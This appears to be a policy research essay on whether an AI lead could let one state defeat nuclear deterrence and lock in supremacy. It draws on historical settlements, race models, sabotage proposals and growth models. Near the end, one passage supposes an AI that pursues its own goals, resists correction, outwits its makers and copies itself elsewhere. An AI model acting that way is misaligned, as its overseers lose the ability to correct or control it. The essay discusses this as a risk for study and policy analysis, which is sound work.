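The demilitarised Rhineland should have been easier to preserve. Germany had freely confirmed its status in the Locarno treaties of 1925, which Britain and Italy guaranteed. Fortna associates both demilitarised zones and outside guarantees with a longer peace. But when German troops entered the zone in March 1936, Italy was quarrelling with Britain and France over its invasion of Ethiopia, and many people in Britain saw little wrong with Germany moving troops into its own territory.

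On 7 March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland, but only a few battalions continued towards the French border. French commanders greatly overestimated the force and told ministers that France would have to mobilise to expel it. An election was weeks away, and Britain would not support a war, so France took no military action. Hitler later said that his troops would have had to withdraw if the French had marched. Historians disagree about whether the Germans would have retreated without a fight, but France almost certainly had the stronger army at the time.

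The military terms collapsed while the victors could still have enforced them, as Moscow's terms in Eastern Europe did in 1989. The victors were no longer united, and many of their citizens now thought the terms unfair. Historians still argue over whether the treaty was too harsh or the victors were too reluctant to enforce it. The two explanations overlap, because it is hard for a democracy to keep threatening war over terms its own voters no longer consider fair.

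One border drawn under the same treaty is still in place. In 1920 people in Schleswig, which Prussia had taken from Denmark in the 1860s, voted on which country to join. The northern zone chose Denmark by about three to one, and the zone south of it chose Germany by an even larger margin. Hitler never formally moved the border, even after Germany occupied all of Denmark in 1940. The residents had chosen it themselves, and few people on either side wanted a change enough to fight for it.

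### Three arrangements at the peak of American power

The United States had no equal in the 1990s, and it made or inherited several settlements that we can follow up to the present.

The Dayton agreement of 1995 ended a war in Bosnia that had killed about 100,000 people. NATO bombed Bosnian Serb forces for more than two weeks while Croatian and Bosnian government troops advanced. American negotiators then took the presidents of Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia to an air base in Dayton, Ohio, and kept them there for three weeks until they reached a deal. The deal divided Bosnia into a federation of Bosniaks and Croats, with 51% of the land, and a Serb republic with 49%. About 60,000 troops under NATO command arrived to enforce it.

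Werner and Yuen's findings suggest that Bosnia's peace would be fragile, because outsiders had pushed hard for it. Yet by 2026 it had lasted three decades, and one likely reason is that the outsiders stayed. The High Representative, an international official, gained the power in 1997 to impose laws and dismiss elected politicians, and the European Union took over the peacekeeping force in 2004.

The Bosnian Serb leader Milorad Dodik threatened secession for years. In 2025 a Bosnian court convicted him of defying the High Representative and banned him from office for six years. The authorities removed him as president of the Serb republic, and one of his allies won the election to replace him. That October the United States lifted its sanctions on Dodik. Nobody yet knows whether the agreement would survive without foreign supervision.

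The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 countries signed in November 1990, began as a bargain between two blocs. It allowed NATO and the Warsaw Pact 20,000 tanks each between the Atlantic and the Urals, and set equal limits on artillery, armoured vehicles, aircraft and helicopters. The Soviet side had far more weapons to destroy. It agreed partly because it could no longer afford the arms race and expected a balanced Europe in return.

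The balance disappeared within months, when the Warsaw Pact dissolved. In 1999 the parties agreed on a version with limits for each country instead of each bloc, but NATO governments refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in 2007, when it was still much weaker than the United States, and formally left in November 2023. NATO members responded by suspending the treaty, so by 2026 it limited neither Russia nor most of the alliance.

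The treaty had still led to the destruction of tens of thousands of weapons, many of which nobody has replaced. But American superiority did not keep Russia in the treaty once it no longer suited Russia. Deterrence protected Russia as it left, because forcing it to stay would have meant threatening a nuclear-armed state over tank inspections, and nobody in Washington thought that was worth trying.

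In the third case, the stronger side withdrew. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from building defences that covered their whole territory. The ban was meant to preserve mutual deterrence and to spare each side from building ever more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. Either party could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk.

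In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He wanted defences against states such as North Korea, and Russia was too weak to do much in response. President Putin called the decision a mistake, and the day after the withdrawal took effect Russia abandoned START II, a treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. In 2018 Putin presented new nuclear weapons designed to get past American defences, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and said they were a response to the American withdrawal. In 2025 President Trump ordered work on a missile shield for the whole United States. The last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

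The ABM Treaty lasted through two decades of Cold War rivalry, when breaking it might have started another arms race with an equal. It lasted only about ten more years once the United States was predominant. After 1991, only its own judgement seems to have stopped the United States from changing the terms. Russia could still have destroyed American cities, but it was never going to start a nuclear war over a lawful withdrawal. A weaker state that signs an arms agreement with an AI leader would have good reason to check how easily the leader could withdraw.

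### Is a world with one dominant state stable?

These cases bear on an argument that the political scientist William Wohlforth made in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), when American power was near its height. He argued that a large enough lead makes the world more peaceful. Great powers have often fought because two of them each expected to become the leading power, or because they misjudged who was stronger. In a unipolar world, no rival can seriously hope to take the lead, and other governments know which side to avoid provoking.

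Wohlforth also expected the arrangement to last. The countries most likely to challenge the United States were all in Europe or Asia, where each had powerful neighbours. If China grew, for example, Japan and India would have reason to work against it before it could threaten North America. The United States, with an ocean on each side, worried its neighbours much less. He thought that if Washington managed its position well, American predominance might last as long as the Cold War had.

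Nuno Monteiro agrees that a world with a single great power cannot have a war between great powers, but he thinks it produces many other wars. By his count, the first two decades after the Cold War made up less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of the time the country had spent at war.

Monteiro traces this to the lack of a rival that could protect small states. During the Cold War, a government that quarrelled with Washington could turn to Moscow. After 1991 it had to look after itself. If it thought the United States might attack, its safest course was to build nuclear weapons, but trying to build them could provoke the attack. His argument fits the invasion of Iraq in 2003, which the American government justified mainly by claiming that Iraq had weapons it turned out not to have, and the American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

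Monteiro thinks a dominant state that stays out of other countries' affairs would not solve the problem, because those countries would then be freer to fight each other. And if it tries to change the status quo in its favour, it gives more states a reason to resist.

Counting years at war probably makes the period look worse than it was. The Korean and Vietnam wars killed more than ten times as many Americans as the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. They also killed several million Koreans and Vietnamese. A period with frequent small wars may still be better than one with a few enormous ones, and would certainly be better than one with a nuclear war.

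Wohlforth's case has held up reasonably well on its main point. No alliance of major powers formed to resist the United States in the 1990s, and no great power has gone to war with it since. But he was mostly explaining why major powers would avoid fighting the leader, and they can avoid that while still changing much of a settlement. Russia left the treaty on conventional forces and the United States left the ABM Treaty, both without a war. Russia also seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, and its nuclear weapons helped deter NATO from sending troops to fight there.

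A state with a large AI lead might get the kind of peace Wohlforth describes if other governments could see how far ahead it was, though AI is hard to measure. Even if its major rivals avoided a fight, Monteiro's argument would still apply to small states that had quarrelled with the leader and had no protector. Some would probably decide they needed a nuclear weapon before the lead grew larger, and the leader would have to decide whether to let them build one.

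## Could an AI lead put one state beyond deterrence?

Small states afraid of the leader would want nuclear weapons because these still deter a vastly stronger opponent. North Korea's economy is tiny beside America's, yet nobody invades it. If an AI lead could remove that protection, it might also remove Russia's and China's, and the leader could then dictate terms to everyone. To do this, the leader would have to stop almost every weapon its rival could fire back. That is much harder than being ahead in AI, though a lead might make governments doubt their deterrents long before the leader could defeat those deterrents.

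### How far ahead was the United States in late 2026?

The best American models that outsiders could test were probably four to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones. To estimate the gap, testers give many models the same tasks and score them on a single scale of ability. They then find when an American model first matched the best Chinese model's score. On the scale used at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance to about 91%.

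In April 2026 CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap for a Chinese model released that June. GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and in hacking tasks it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, found an average gap of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

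The gap seemed to shrink in the first half of 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute found that recent open models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark, *Import AI 465*, 2026). In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models in one set of coding tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) presented this as undermining the comfortable estimates in Washington.

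The British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3 together, giving it 41 known software flaws to exploit (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It never ran its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29.

Other reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in March and called it effectively closed, according to Business Today (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3% in October. But SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* found that the gap could be anywhere from 1.4% to 6.8%, depending on the method. Percentages also hide differences on hard tasks, because strong models all score near the top on easy ones. CAISI's scores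 for GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview show this clearly:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Fixing faults in real software | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Exploiting flaws in a browser engine | 21.4% | 57.2% |

Anyone planning to break into a command system would care much more about the last row than the first.

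The gap may have begun to widen again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) put China's possible lag at up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The causes Ahmed listed were export controls, China's still-maturing chip industry and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival model's outputs.

None of these tests covers what companies and armies keep secret. A lead of a few months would also matter much more if progress sped up.

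### Why some people expect a lead to be decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and influential case in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could defeat even a nuclear deterrent. He pointed to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. He credited this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and expected superintelligence to bring that much progress in a few years. He thought better sensors might then find submarines, and swarms of tiny drones might sabotage missiles before launch.

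In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang also say that a breakthrough could let one state disarm its rivals, but they conclude that those rivals would try to prevent such a breakthrough.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War shows only that a large technological lead can win a conventional war with few losses. Against a nuclear power, stopping most of the warheads isn't enough. Suppose a rival has 200 warheads that could reach the leader's cities. The leader destroys 95% of them on the ground or at sea, which leaves ten. It blocks the launch orders to half of those, and its defences shoot down 80% of the rest. On average, one warhead still gets through. If each warhead's fate is independent of the others, the chance that none does is only 37%.

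The leader would have to cut each warhead's chance of arriving to about one in 3,900 to have a 95% chance of escaping unharmed. Real warheads' chances of arriving are also not independent, because if the leader misses one submarine, it misses every missile on board.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Submarines and truck-mounted missiles survive mainly because an attacker doesn't know where they are. AI could help an attacker find them by combining faint clues from satellites, sonar, radar and intercepted signals fast enough to direct a strike before the target moved. The attacker would have to find nearly all of them and hit them at almost the same moment, since any crew that survived the first explosions could fire.

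Fearon's chapter in the Perry World House volume lists many ways to make this search harder. A defender can build decoys, keep bombers in the air, and have commanders choose their routes by coin toss, which no AI can predict because it has no way of getting the information it would need. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, China could put missile submarines in Lake Qinghai and Russia could put them in Lake Baikal, since foreign navies can't reach either lake. Fearon notes that a frightened state could also hide weapons on the seabed, in space or inside its opponent's territory.

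Edward Geist of RAND, an American research organisation, goes further in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). He argues that matching so many ambiguous signals to real objects may be beyond any possible computer. With 20 blips on one sensor and 20 on another, there are more than two billion billion ways to pair them up. But such results usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases, and good approximations might be enough for an attacker. Decoys seem a better reason for doubt, because a defender can keep adding them.

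These countermeasures take time and money. Fearon's argument applies to a state that has arranged its forces well, and China is less well placed than Russia. China had roughly 600 warheads in 2025, far fewer than Russia or the United States, and its submarines are noisier than American ones. It could disperse its missile trucks and raise its alert level within days, but building a new submarine fleet would take many years. If one state's AI lead grew very quickly, its rival might still be relying on forces designed before that lead.

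### Disabling command systems

An attacker could stop the order to fire the missiles rather than attack the missiles themselves. This is where AI has made the most visible progress. In one test, the strongest American models now carry out most of a network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, but the network has no active defenders and the models start from inside it.

Nuclear command systems are already largely cut off from the internet, and governments could separate them more strictly. Strong encryption and printed code tables could also prevent an intruder who reached the radio link from forging an order. Disconnecting a system from the internet does not protect it completely. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010 although they were not connected to the internet, probably because somebody carried it in on a USB stick.

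Even a successful break-in would probably not cut the links for long. Engineers could repair them or send orders some other way, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before then. Some states have also prepared for losing these links. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions for the commander if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system, called Dead Hand, that could pass on launch orders after its leaders were dead.

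Rendall and colleagues point out that such automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind. It would make an attack on the command system less likely to succeed, but it would also make a false alarm more likely to lead to war.

Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could extort or brainwash the people in the chain of command. He adds that a country facing such an AI would have lost much more than its deterrent.

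### Intercepting what remains

Missile defence would be easiest if the earlier steps had gone well, because few missiles would be left to intercept. AI might help by telling warheads from decoys and assigning interceptors faster than people can. The leading state might also use automated factories to build interceptors in enormous numbers.

Fearon considers a near-perfect defence even less likely than a perfect first strike. Hypersonic missiles can change course in flight, and weapons that travel part of the way in orbit can approach from unexpected directions. Cheap decoys multiply the objects that the defence has to track. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, is meant to cross an ocean underwater, where no missile shield could stop it.

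A missile shield would not stop a bomb that arrives by lorry or ship. Fearon asks why a state could not smuggle in small nuclear devices when smugglers already move huge volumes of drugs. Ukraine used a similar method in June 2025, when it hid drones in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and destroyed bombers on their airfields. A good missile shield would therefore push a rival towards hiding weapons near its opponent's cities, where they would be harder to count in a treaty and easier to lose control of.

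### Being sure enough to strike

Suppose the harm from retaliation would be a hundred times as great as the benefit the leader hoped to gain by disarming its rival. The expected benefit of an attack would then outweigh the expected harm only if the chance of complete success was above 99%. The leader might well get an estimate that high from its AI, but it would struggle to check it. Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike on a real opponent. The plan would depend on thousands of steps and machines that had never worked together, and a simulation would be reliable only if its assumptions about the enemy were right.

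Hacking makes both sides more uncertain. A general who knows that hackers may be inside the army's networks has less reason to trust any complicated plan, including a surprise attack. Fearon thinks this could make war slightly less likely if both sides are equally exposed. He is less sure about a case where one side's AI could remove every hacker from its own networks while blinding the other side.

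In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani consider the same three technical routes and also doubt that AI will soon give any state enough certainty to attack a major nuclear power. They warn that governments may react to the fear of such a breakthrough by building more weapons or holding them at higher readiness.

The sceptics have the stronger technical argument for now, mostly because the attacker must succeed at everything while the defender needs only one method that works. Their argument is weakest on speed, because most of the countermeasures assume that the defender sees the danger coming and has time to respond.

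### When the loser of the race can still retaliate

Tan's model of an AI race leads to a much darker conclusion because it assumes that the loser is defenceless. In the model, the prospect of a shared disaster deters nobody. Suppose deploying an AI costs 1, the chance that it works safely is 90%, a failure costs each side 100, and the winner takes the whole prize. The side that comes second faces the same risk of disaster, so deploying first is better if the prize is worth more than 1/0.9, or about 1.1. But deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than (1 + 0.1 × 100)/0.9, or about 12.2.

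Between 1.1 and 12.2, each side deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the suicide region. If each side lost 1,000 in a failure, the top of the range would rise to about 112 and the bottom would stay at 1.1, so a worse disaster only makes the region larger.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a side that waits can expect to survive, so a worse war makes attacking less attractive. In the model, the winner of the AI race is so superior that the loser has no credible second strike. Fearon disputes this assumption, which is missing from the list of the model's limitations.

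The assumption makes a great difference, because even a rather unreliable deterrent makes the size of the disaster matter again. Suppose the winner's AI works, but trying to subdue its rival carries a 5% chance of nuclear retaliation that does 1,000 in damage. Coming first is now better only if the prize exceeds 1.1 + 0.05 × 1,000, or about 51. If retaliation did twice as much damage, the prize would have to exceed about 101.

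The threat of retaliation would discourage the winner of the race from using its AI to conquer its rival. It would do much less to discourage anyone from deploying the AI to cure diseases or earn money, and the same system might be able to do all of these. A secure deterrent could therefore remove conquest, the largest prize in the race, and still leave both sides in a hurry to develop AI.

### Deterring the bid for supremacy

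Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterring a state before it gains a decisive lead, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made an aggressive bid for supremacy, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert tampering, go on to cyberattacks on power or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Since each state would expect this, none would make such a bid. The three think the great powers are already in roughly this situation, and suggest making it safer by building data centres far from cities and agreeing in advance on which actions would bring which response.

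The threat works only if rivals can tell when a state has crossed the line. Satellites can spot a new missile silo, but a data centre looks much the same whether it is serving customers or training a dangerous model, and the decisive step might be a better algorithm, which satellites can't see. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the line would have to come well before the dangerous stage, because by then progress might be too fast for anyone to notice and respond. An early line would be safer but would forbid much ordinary research.

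Sabotage may also achieve too little. Saboteurs can wreck chips and transformers, but researchers keep what they know, and a copy of a trained model fits on a few disks. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raise this kind of doubt in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). If an attack delayed the victim by only a few months, the victim might rebuild underground and work faster. The delay would matter more if the attacker were close enough behind to catch up.

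Sabotage could also lead to escalation. Under nuclear deterrence, a state has to act only after an attack, whereas sabotage requires somebody to act first, against a nuclear-armed country that may regard its AI project as vital. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made this criticism in a 2025 reply to the proposal. Covert sabotage might cause less anger than bombing, but it would also be a weaker warning, since the victim might blame its own engineers for the fault.

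The proposal looks more workable as part of a settlement than as a substitute for one. In the Perry World House volume, Miles Brundage distinguishes a pre-emptive strike from a threat to punish violations of agreed safety standards. With an agreed standard, a government knows what it must avoid and can show it has complied by inviting inspectors. The threat of sabotage would then protect terms both sides had accepted, much as the Western garrisons, backed by American power, protected the rules for Berlin.

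### Would a government really attack a rival's AI projects?

States have gone to war because they feared a rival's growing power, but Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might fail to end the programme. And the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either starting a war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. For the last point, they cite *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash.

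The first reason is getting weaker. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI, and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. Leaders who believe that may see a rival's data centres as a threat.

China, as the country behind, would have more reason to attack, but its government does not seem to see the contest in these terms. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Chan described the government's goal as putting AI to use throughout the economy, not building a human-level general intelligence. Rendall and colleagues also see little public sign that China is racing for superintelligence, though they think American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

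An attack on a rival's data centres is still possible. In 1962 the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to get missiles out of Cuba, and a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The AI race could also make a war over Taiwan and its chip factories more likely, even if neither side decided to bomb a data centre.

These doubts are a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, in which the United States races ahead and then uses its lead to set up an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues observe that China would first have to let the United States gain that lead, and would then have to give in to pressure or be defeated with acceptable losses. If China's deterrent still worked, it would have good reason to refuse any term that threatened its survival.

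### What each outcome would mean for a settlement

If deterrence held, an AI lead would affect the terms of many disputes without giving the leader control. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. China or Russia could still accept more risk than a more advanced opponent if its own survival were at stake. The leader might do better in limited fights over an island or a border district. The two sides could then agree on terms that favoured the leader on peripheral issues and respected the rival's vital interests. Such a settlement could outlast the lead, because each side could still punish an attack after the lead was gone.

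Deterrence could also become doubtful, which seems the most likely result of a large and fast-growing lead. Karl Mueller stresses in his chapter of the Perry World House volume that stability depends on what leaders believe. If China's leaders thought the United States might soon be able to disarm them, they could add warheads, prepare to launch on warning or hand part of the launch decision to machines. In a crisis, each side might fear that the other was about to strike, even if the disarming technology did not work.

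Terms that a rival accepted out of fear would be fragile, because the rival might have overestimated the leader and would want to reopen the agreement if it found out. A more durable settlement would reduce the doubt about whether the rival could still retaliate, for instance by limiting submarine tracking or, as the ABM Treaty did, missile defenses. Both sides could gain from such limits, but the leader would have to give up part of the advantage it was hoping to use.

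If deterrence were gone, the settlement would rest on dominance. The leading state could set terms on anything, including its rival's arsenal. It would probably first demand that the rival give up the means of restoring its deterrent.

All of this assumes that the leading state controls its AI. A state could win the race and find that its AI pursued its own goals, resisted correction and outwitted the people in charge. Rendall and colleagues note that the AI itself might then lead the hierarchy its makers had hoped to lead. No state would be dominant, and retaliation against a country would not necessarily deter an AI that could copy itself elsewhere. Fearon's defence of nuclear deterrence doesn't cover this case, and he writes that he has no considered view on it.

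Distrust between the rivals makes a race to deploy more likely. In Tan's model, suppose a government thinks its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 85%. If a disaster is again counted as a loss of 100, the government's expected loss is 5 lower with its own AI deployed than with its rival's. That difference is more than the cost of deploying, so the government would deploy first to keep its rival from doing so, even if the prize were worth nothing. Its rival might think its own AI is the safer one and do the same.

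## How long could AI-based supremacy last?

Terms that rest on dominance alone can last no longer than the dominance does. The victors of 1918 enforced their terms for less than twenty years, and the Soviet Union enforced its terms in Eastern Europe for about forty. Some researchers think that AI-based supremacy could last for centuries, or even millions of years. It would last that long only if no rival caught up and the leading state remained able and willing to enforce its terms.

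### Why a lead might grow instead of fading

Technological leads have usually faded, even when the leader tried to protect them. Britain barred skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and banned the export of many machines until 1843. But Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs and sailed for America in 1789. Within a few years he was running a mill in Rhode Island. By 1914 the United States and Germany had overtaken Britain in manufacturing.

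Tom Davidson describes how AI might break this pattern in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). In recent history, economies have doubled about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio between the sizes of their economies stays the same. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any work a person can, might change this. A country could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, then spend the extra output they produce on still more of them. The growth rate would then rise as the economy grew.

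Davidson represents this with the equation

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t),

where Y0 is the size of the economy at the start, t is time, and k sets how strongly size raises growth. At any moment the economy grows at a rate of k times its current size, so the larger of two economies also grows faster. With k = 0.01 and t in years, an economy of size 2 starts out growing at 2% a year and an economy of size 1 at 1%:

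| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 48 | 50 | 1.92 | 26 |

By year 48 the leader is growing at 50% a year and the follower still at less than 2%. The follower reaches each level of output exactly 50 years after the leader, but the gap in output between them widens as growth speeds up.

The formula gives the leader an infinite economy in year 50, so it must break down before then. Davidson expects growth to stop when technology reaches its limits, after which followers would catch up. He calls his conclusions tentative and notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

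### What the leader would have to prevent

Countries trade, so the economies that matter may be groups of trading partners. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it acted alone, the countries producing the other three quarters could trade with one another and outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks a country or bloc would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar gain would take the United States to about 70%. (A share of a quarter can't rise eightfold, but if American output rose eightfold while everyone else's stood still, the American share would be about 73%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

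No country can make everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be costly. In Davidson's example, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third, which would be terrible but would leave their shares of world output unchanged. If economies were doubling every year by then, the leader would make up the loss in less than two years. Just threatening to stop trading might win the leader a deal that kept it ahead.

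The spread of technology is a much stronger objection. Copying is easier than inventing, which is partly why Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades. Davidson thinks OpenAI made systems like o1 much easier to build just by announcing the model with a graph of how its results improved with more computing time. Rivals can also distil a model if its maker sells access to it, and they can buy a robot and take it apart to see how it works.

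AGI would also be most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and manual workers, and most of those are outside the United States. For example, American AI companies would compete to sell their services to German manufacturers. German factories would then build many of the new robots, and those robots would build the next generation of robots in Germany too.

Davidson concludes that the leader would have to block this spread deliberately, giving up profitable sales and making itself poorer for a while so that others fell further behind. He doubts that Americans would want to do this to fellow democracies, but a small group that had seized power might. The United States and its allies might also do it to authoritarian countries, as they have begun to with export controls on chips. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies, has argued that stopping China from evading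 those controls and from distilling American models might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, compared with a present gap of less than a year.

The leader's success in blocking rivals would depend on who else had capable AI. If only the leader had it, foreign engineers would reverse-engineer its products at human speed, and each product would be obsolete by the time they had copied it. If rivals had AI that was only slightly worse, or could rent the leader's, copying might speed up about as much as invention.

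A leader that expected others to catch up could also use its lead to take something they couldn't copy, such as resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson suggests that a country with 90% of world output might claim a similar share of the solar system's resources and keep it after losing its technological lead. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, but any party can leave on a year's notice. In a Forethought podcast, Davidson and the researcher Avi Parrack discuss whether the United States could keep its rivals out of space. SpaceX's Starship rocket might give the country about 99% of the world's launch capacity, though rivals would probably fight back.

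### A model with copying built in

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, models competition between two economies in which the follower is copying the leader all along. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if its lead keeps growing by itself, to the point where the follower can no longer restore the balance in any useful time. The model tracks three gaps between them:

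- x, the gap in the quality of their AI
- z, the gap in how widely they use it
- h, the gap in hardware, such as chips, data centres and power supply

Each gap is a difference in logarithms, so 0 means parity and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. Once any initial head start has faded, and as long as there is enough hardware, the gaps change at these rates:

- x changes at λx·x + β·z
- z changes at ρ·x + λz·z
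- h changes at λh·h + μ·y, where y is the gap in income

A negative λ means that a gap tends to close, for instance because the follower copies the leader. Three other terms widen the gaps. The leader's AI improves as it learns from wider use (β), better AI is worth using more widely (ρ), and extra income pays for more hardware (μ). A further term holds the leader back if it tries to use more AI than its hardware can run.

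A lead can reinforce itself in three ways. Better AI could speed up AI research so much that λx becomes positive, a scenario usually called an intelligence explosion. Wider use could improve the AI, which would lead to still wider use. Or the leader could spend its extra income on hardware, run more AI, learn from that, and earn still more.

With plenty of hardware and fast investment, the gaps x and z close if λx + λz is below zero and λxλz is greater than βρ. Suppose copying alone would shrink each gap by 20% a year, but each gap also adds 10% of its size to the other every year. If the gaps start equal, both shrink by a net 10% a year, and an income lead of 22% falls to less than 3% in 20 years. If copying is just as easy but each gap adds 30% to the other, both grow by 10% a year, and after 20 years the leader's income is more than four times the other side's.

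A shortage of hardware can protect the lead, though it may also hold the leader back. When investment is fast, the lead can grow if βμ is greater than λx(λh + μ), meaning that the leader buys hardware and learns from it faster than the follower can catch up. Slower investment mostly gives the follower more time.

Nobody knows the real values of the model's parameters, so Sytsma ran it 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about a fifth of the runs, the system was stable and early leads tended to disappear. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the lead grew so slowly that after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's. With fast investment, lengthening the initial head start from three months to two years raised the share of runs with a hundredfold lead from 46%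 to 62%, but barely changed how often the two sides converged.

Sytsma also tested two policies the follower could adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. Full-stack denial slows the leader's research and its access to hardware, and ecosystem containment keeps the leader's AI out of other markets. The table shows how often the strongest version of each prevented a hundredfold lead. The median times come from Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*.

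| What drove the lead | Runs that reached 100-fold | Median time to get there | Prevented by denial | Prevented by containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research that speeds itself up | 1,942 | about 10 years | 11.5% | 0.8% |
| Hardware spending or learning from use | 82 | about 14.5 years | 92.8% | 19.3% |

Acting earlier usually worked better. But a country with a fifth of its rival's income might not be able to cut off the rival's chip supply at all, so the success rates for denial look optimistic.

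The choice of ranges explains much of the overall result. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of the runs assumed that a lead in AI quality would lead to a larger one, and none of those could converge. Of the roughly 1,500 other runs, more than half converged and only 82 reached a hundredfold gap. We therefore can't use the simulations to estimate how likely lasting dominance is, but they suggest that an extreme lead within 20 years depends mostly on whether AI research speeds itself up faster than others can copy the results.

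### Where the two models disagree

Economic size matters most in Davidson's argument. A country with less than half of world output can't outgrow the rest if the others trade with each other and have similar AI. Sytsma's argument has no such threshold, so a leader that is barely ahead can become dominant if the feedback is strong enough.

Davidson thinks copying will probably defeat the leader unless the leader makes a large effort to stop it. In Sytsma's model, however, a lead can grow even while technology spreads, because a follower that has copied the best AI may still lack the hardware to run it widely. Sytsma's treatment of copying seems more realistic, since a stolen model is of limited use without data centres.

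However, Sytsma's equations put no upper limit on growth, whereas Davidson expects growth to reach one. Sytsma acknowledges that if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, a runaway lead would eventually stop growing, though at a very large size. The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and reliably does what its owners want, and it leaves out trade in goods between the two sides.

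Neither model includes war, and a large income would not by itself overcome a nuclear deterrent. But a state that stayed far ahead for decades could use that time to work on defeating its rivals' deterrents, while the rivals would have less and less to spend on protecting them.

### Rules enforced by machines

Even if nobody caught up, people inside the leading state might stop enforcing its terms, as Soviet leaders did in 1989. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could remove this weakness. They think an institution run by AGI could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They claim this would be feasible but don't predict that anyone will do it.

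The institution would first have to preserve its goals exactly. Written laws leave gaps, and the people who write them die. But the founders could spend years explaining to an AI what they meant, then store that AI and consult it about new cases. Computers can also correct copying errors almost perfectly by comparing several copies. If each copy of a file has an independent 1% chance of damage, the chance that most of three copies are damaged is about 1 in 3,400. With five copies it is about 1 in 100,000.

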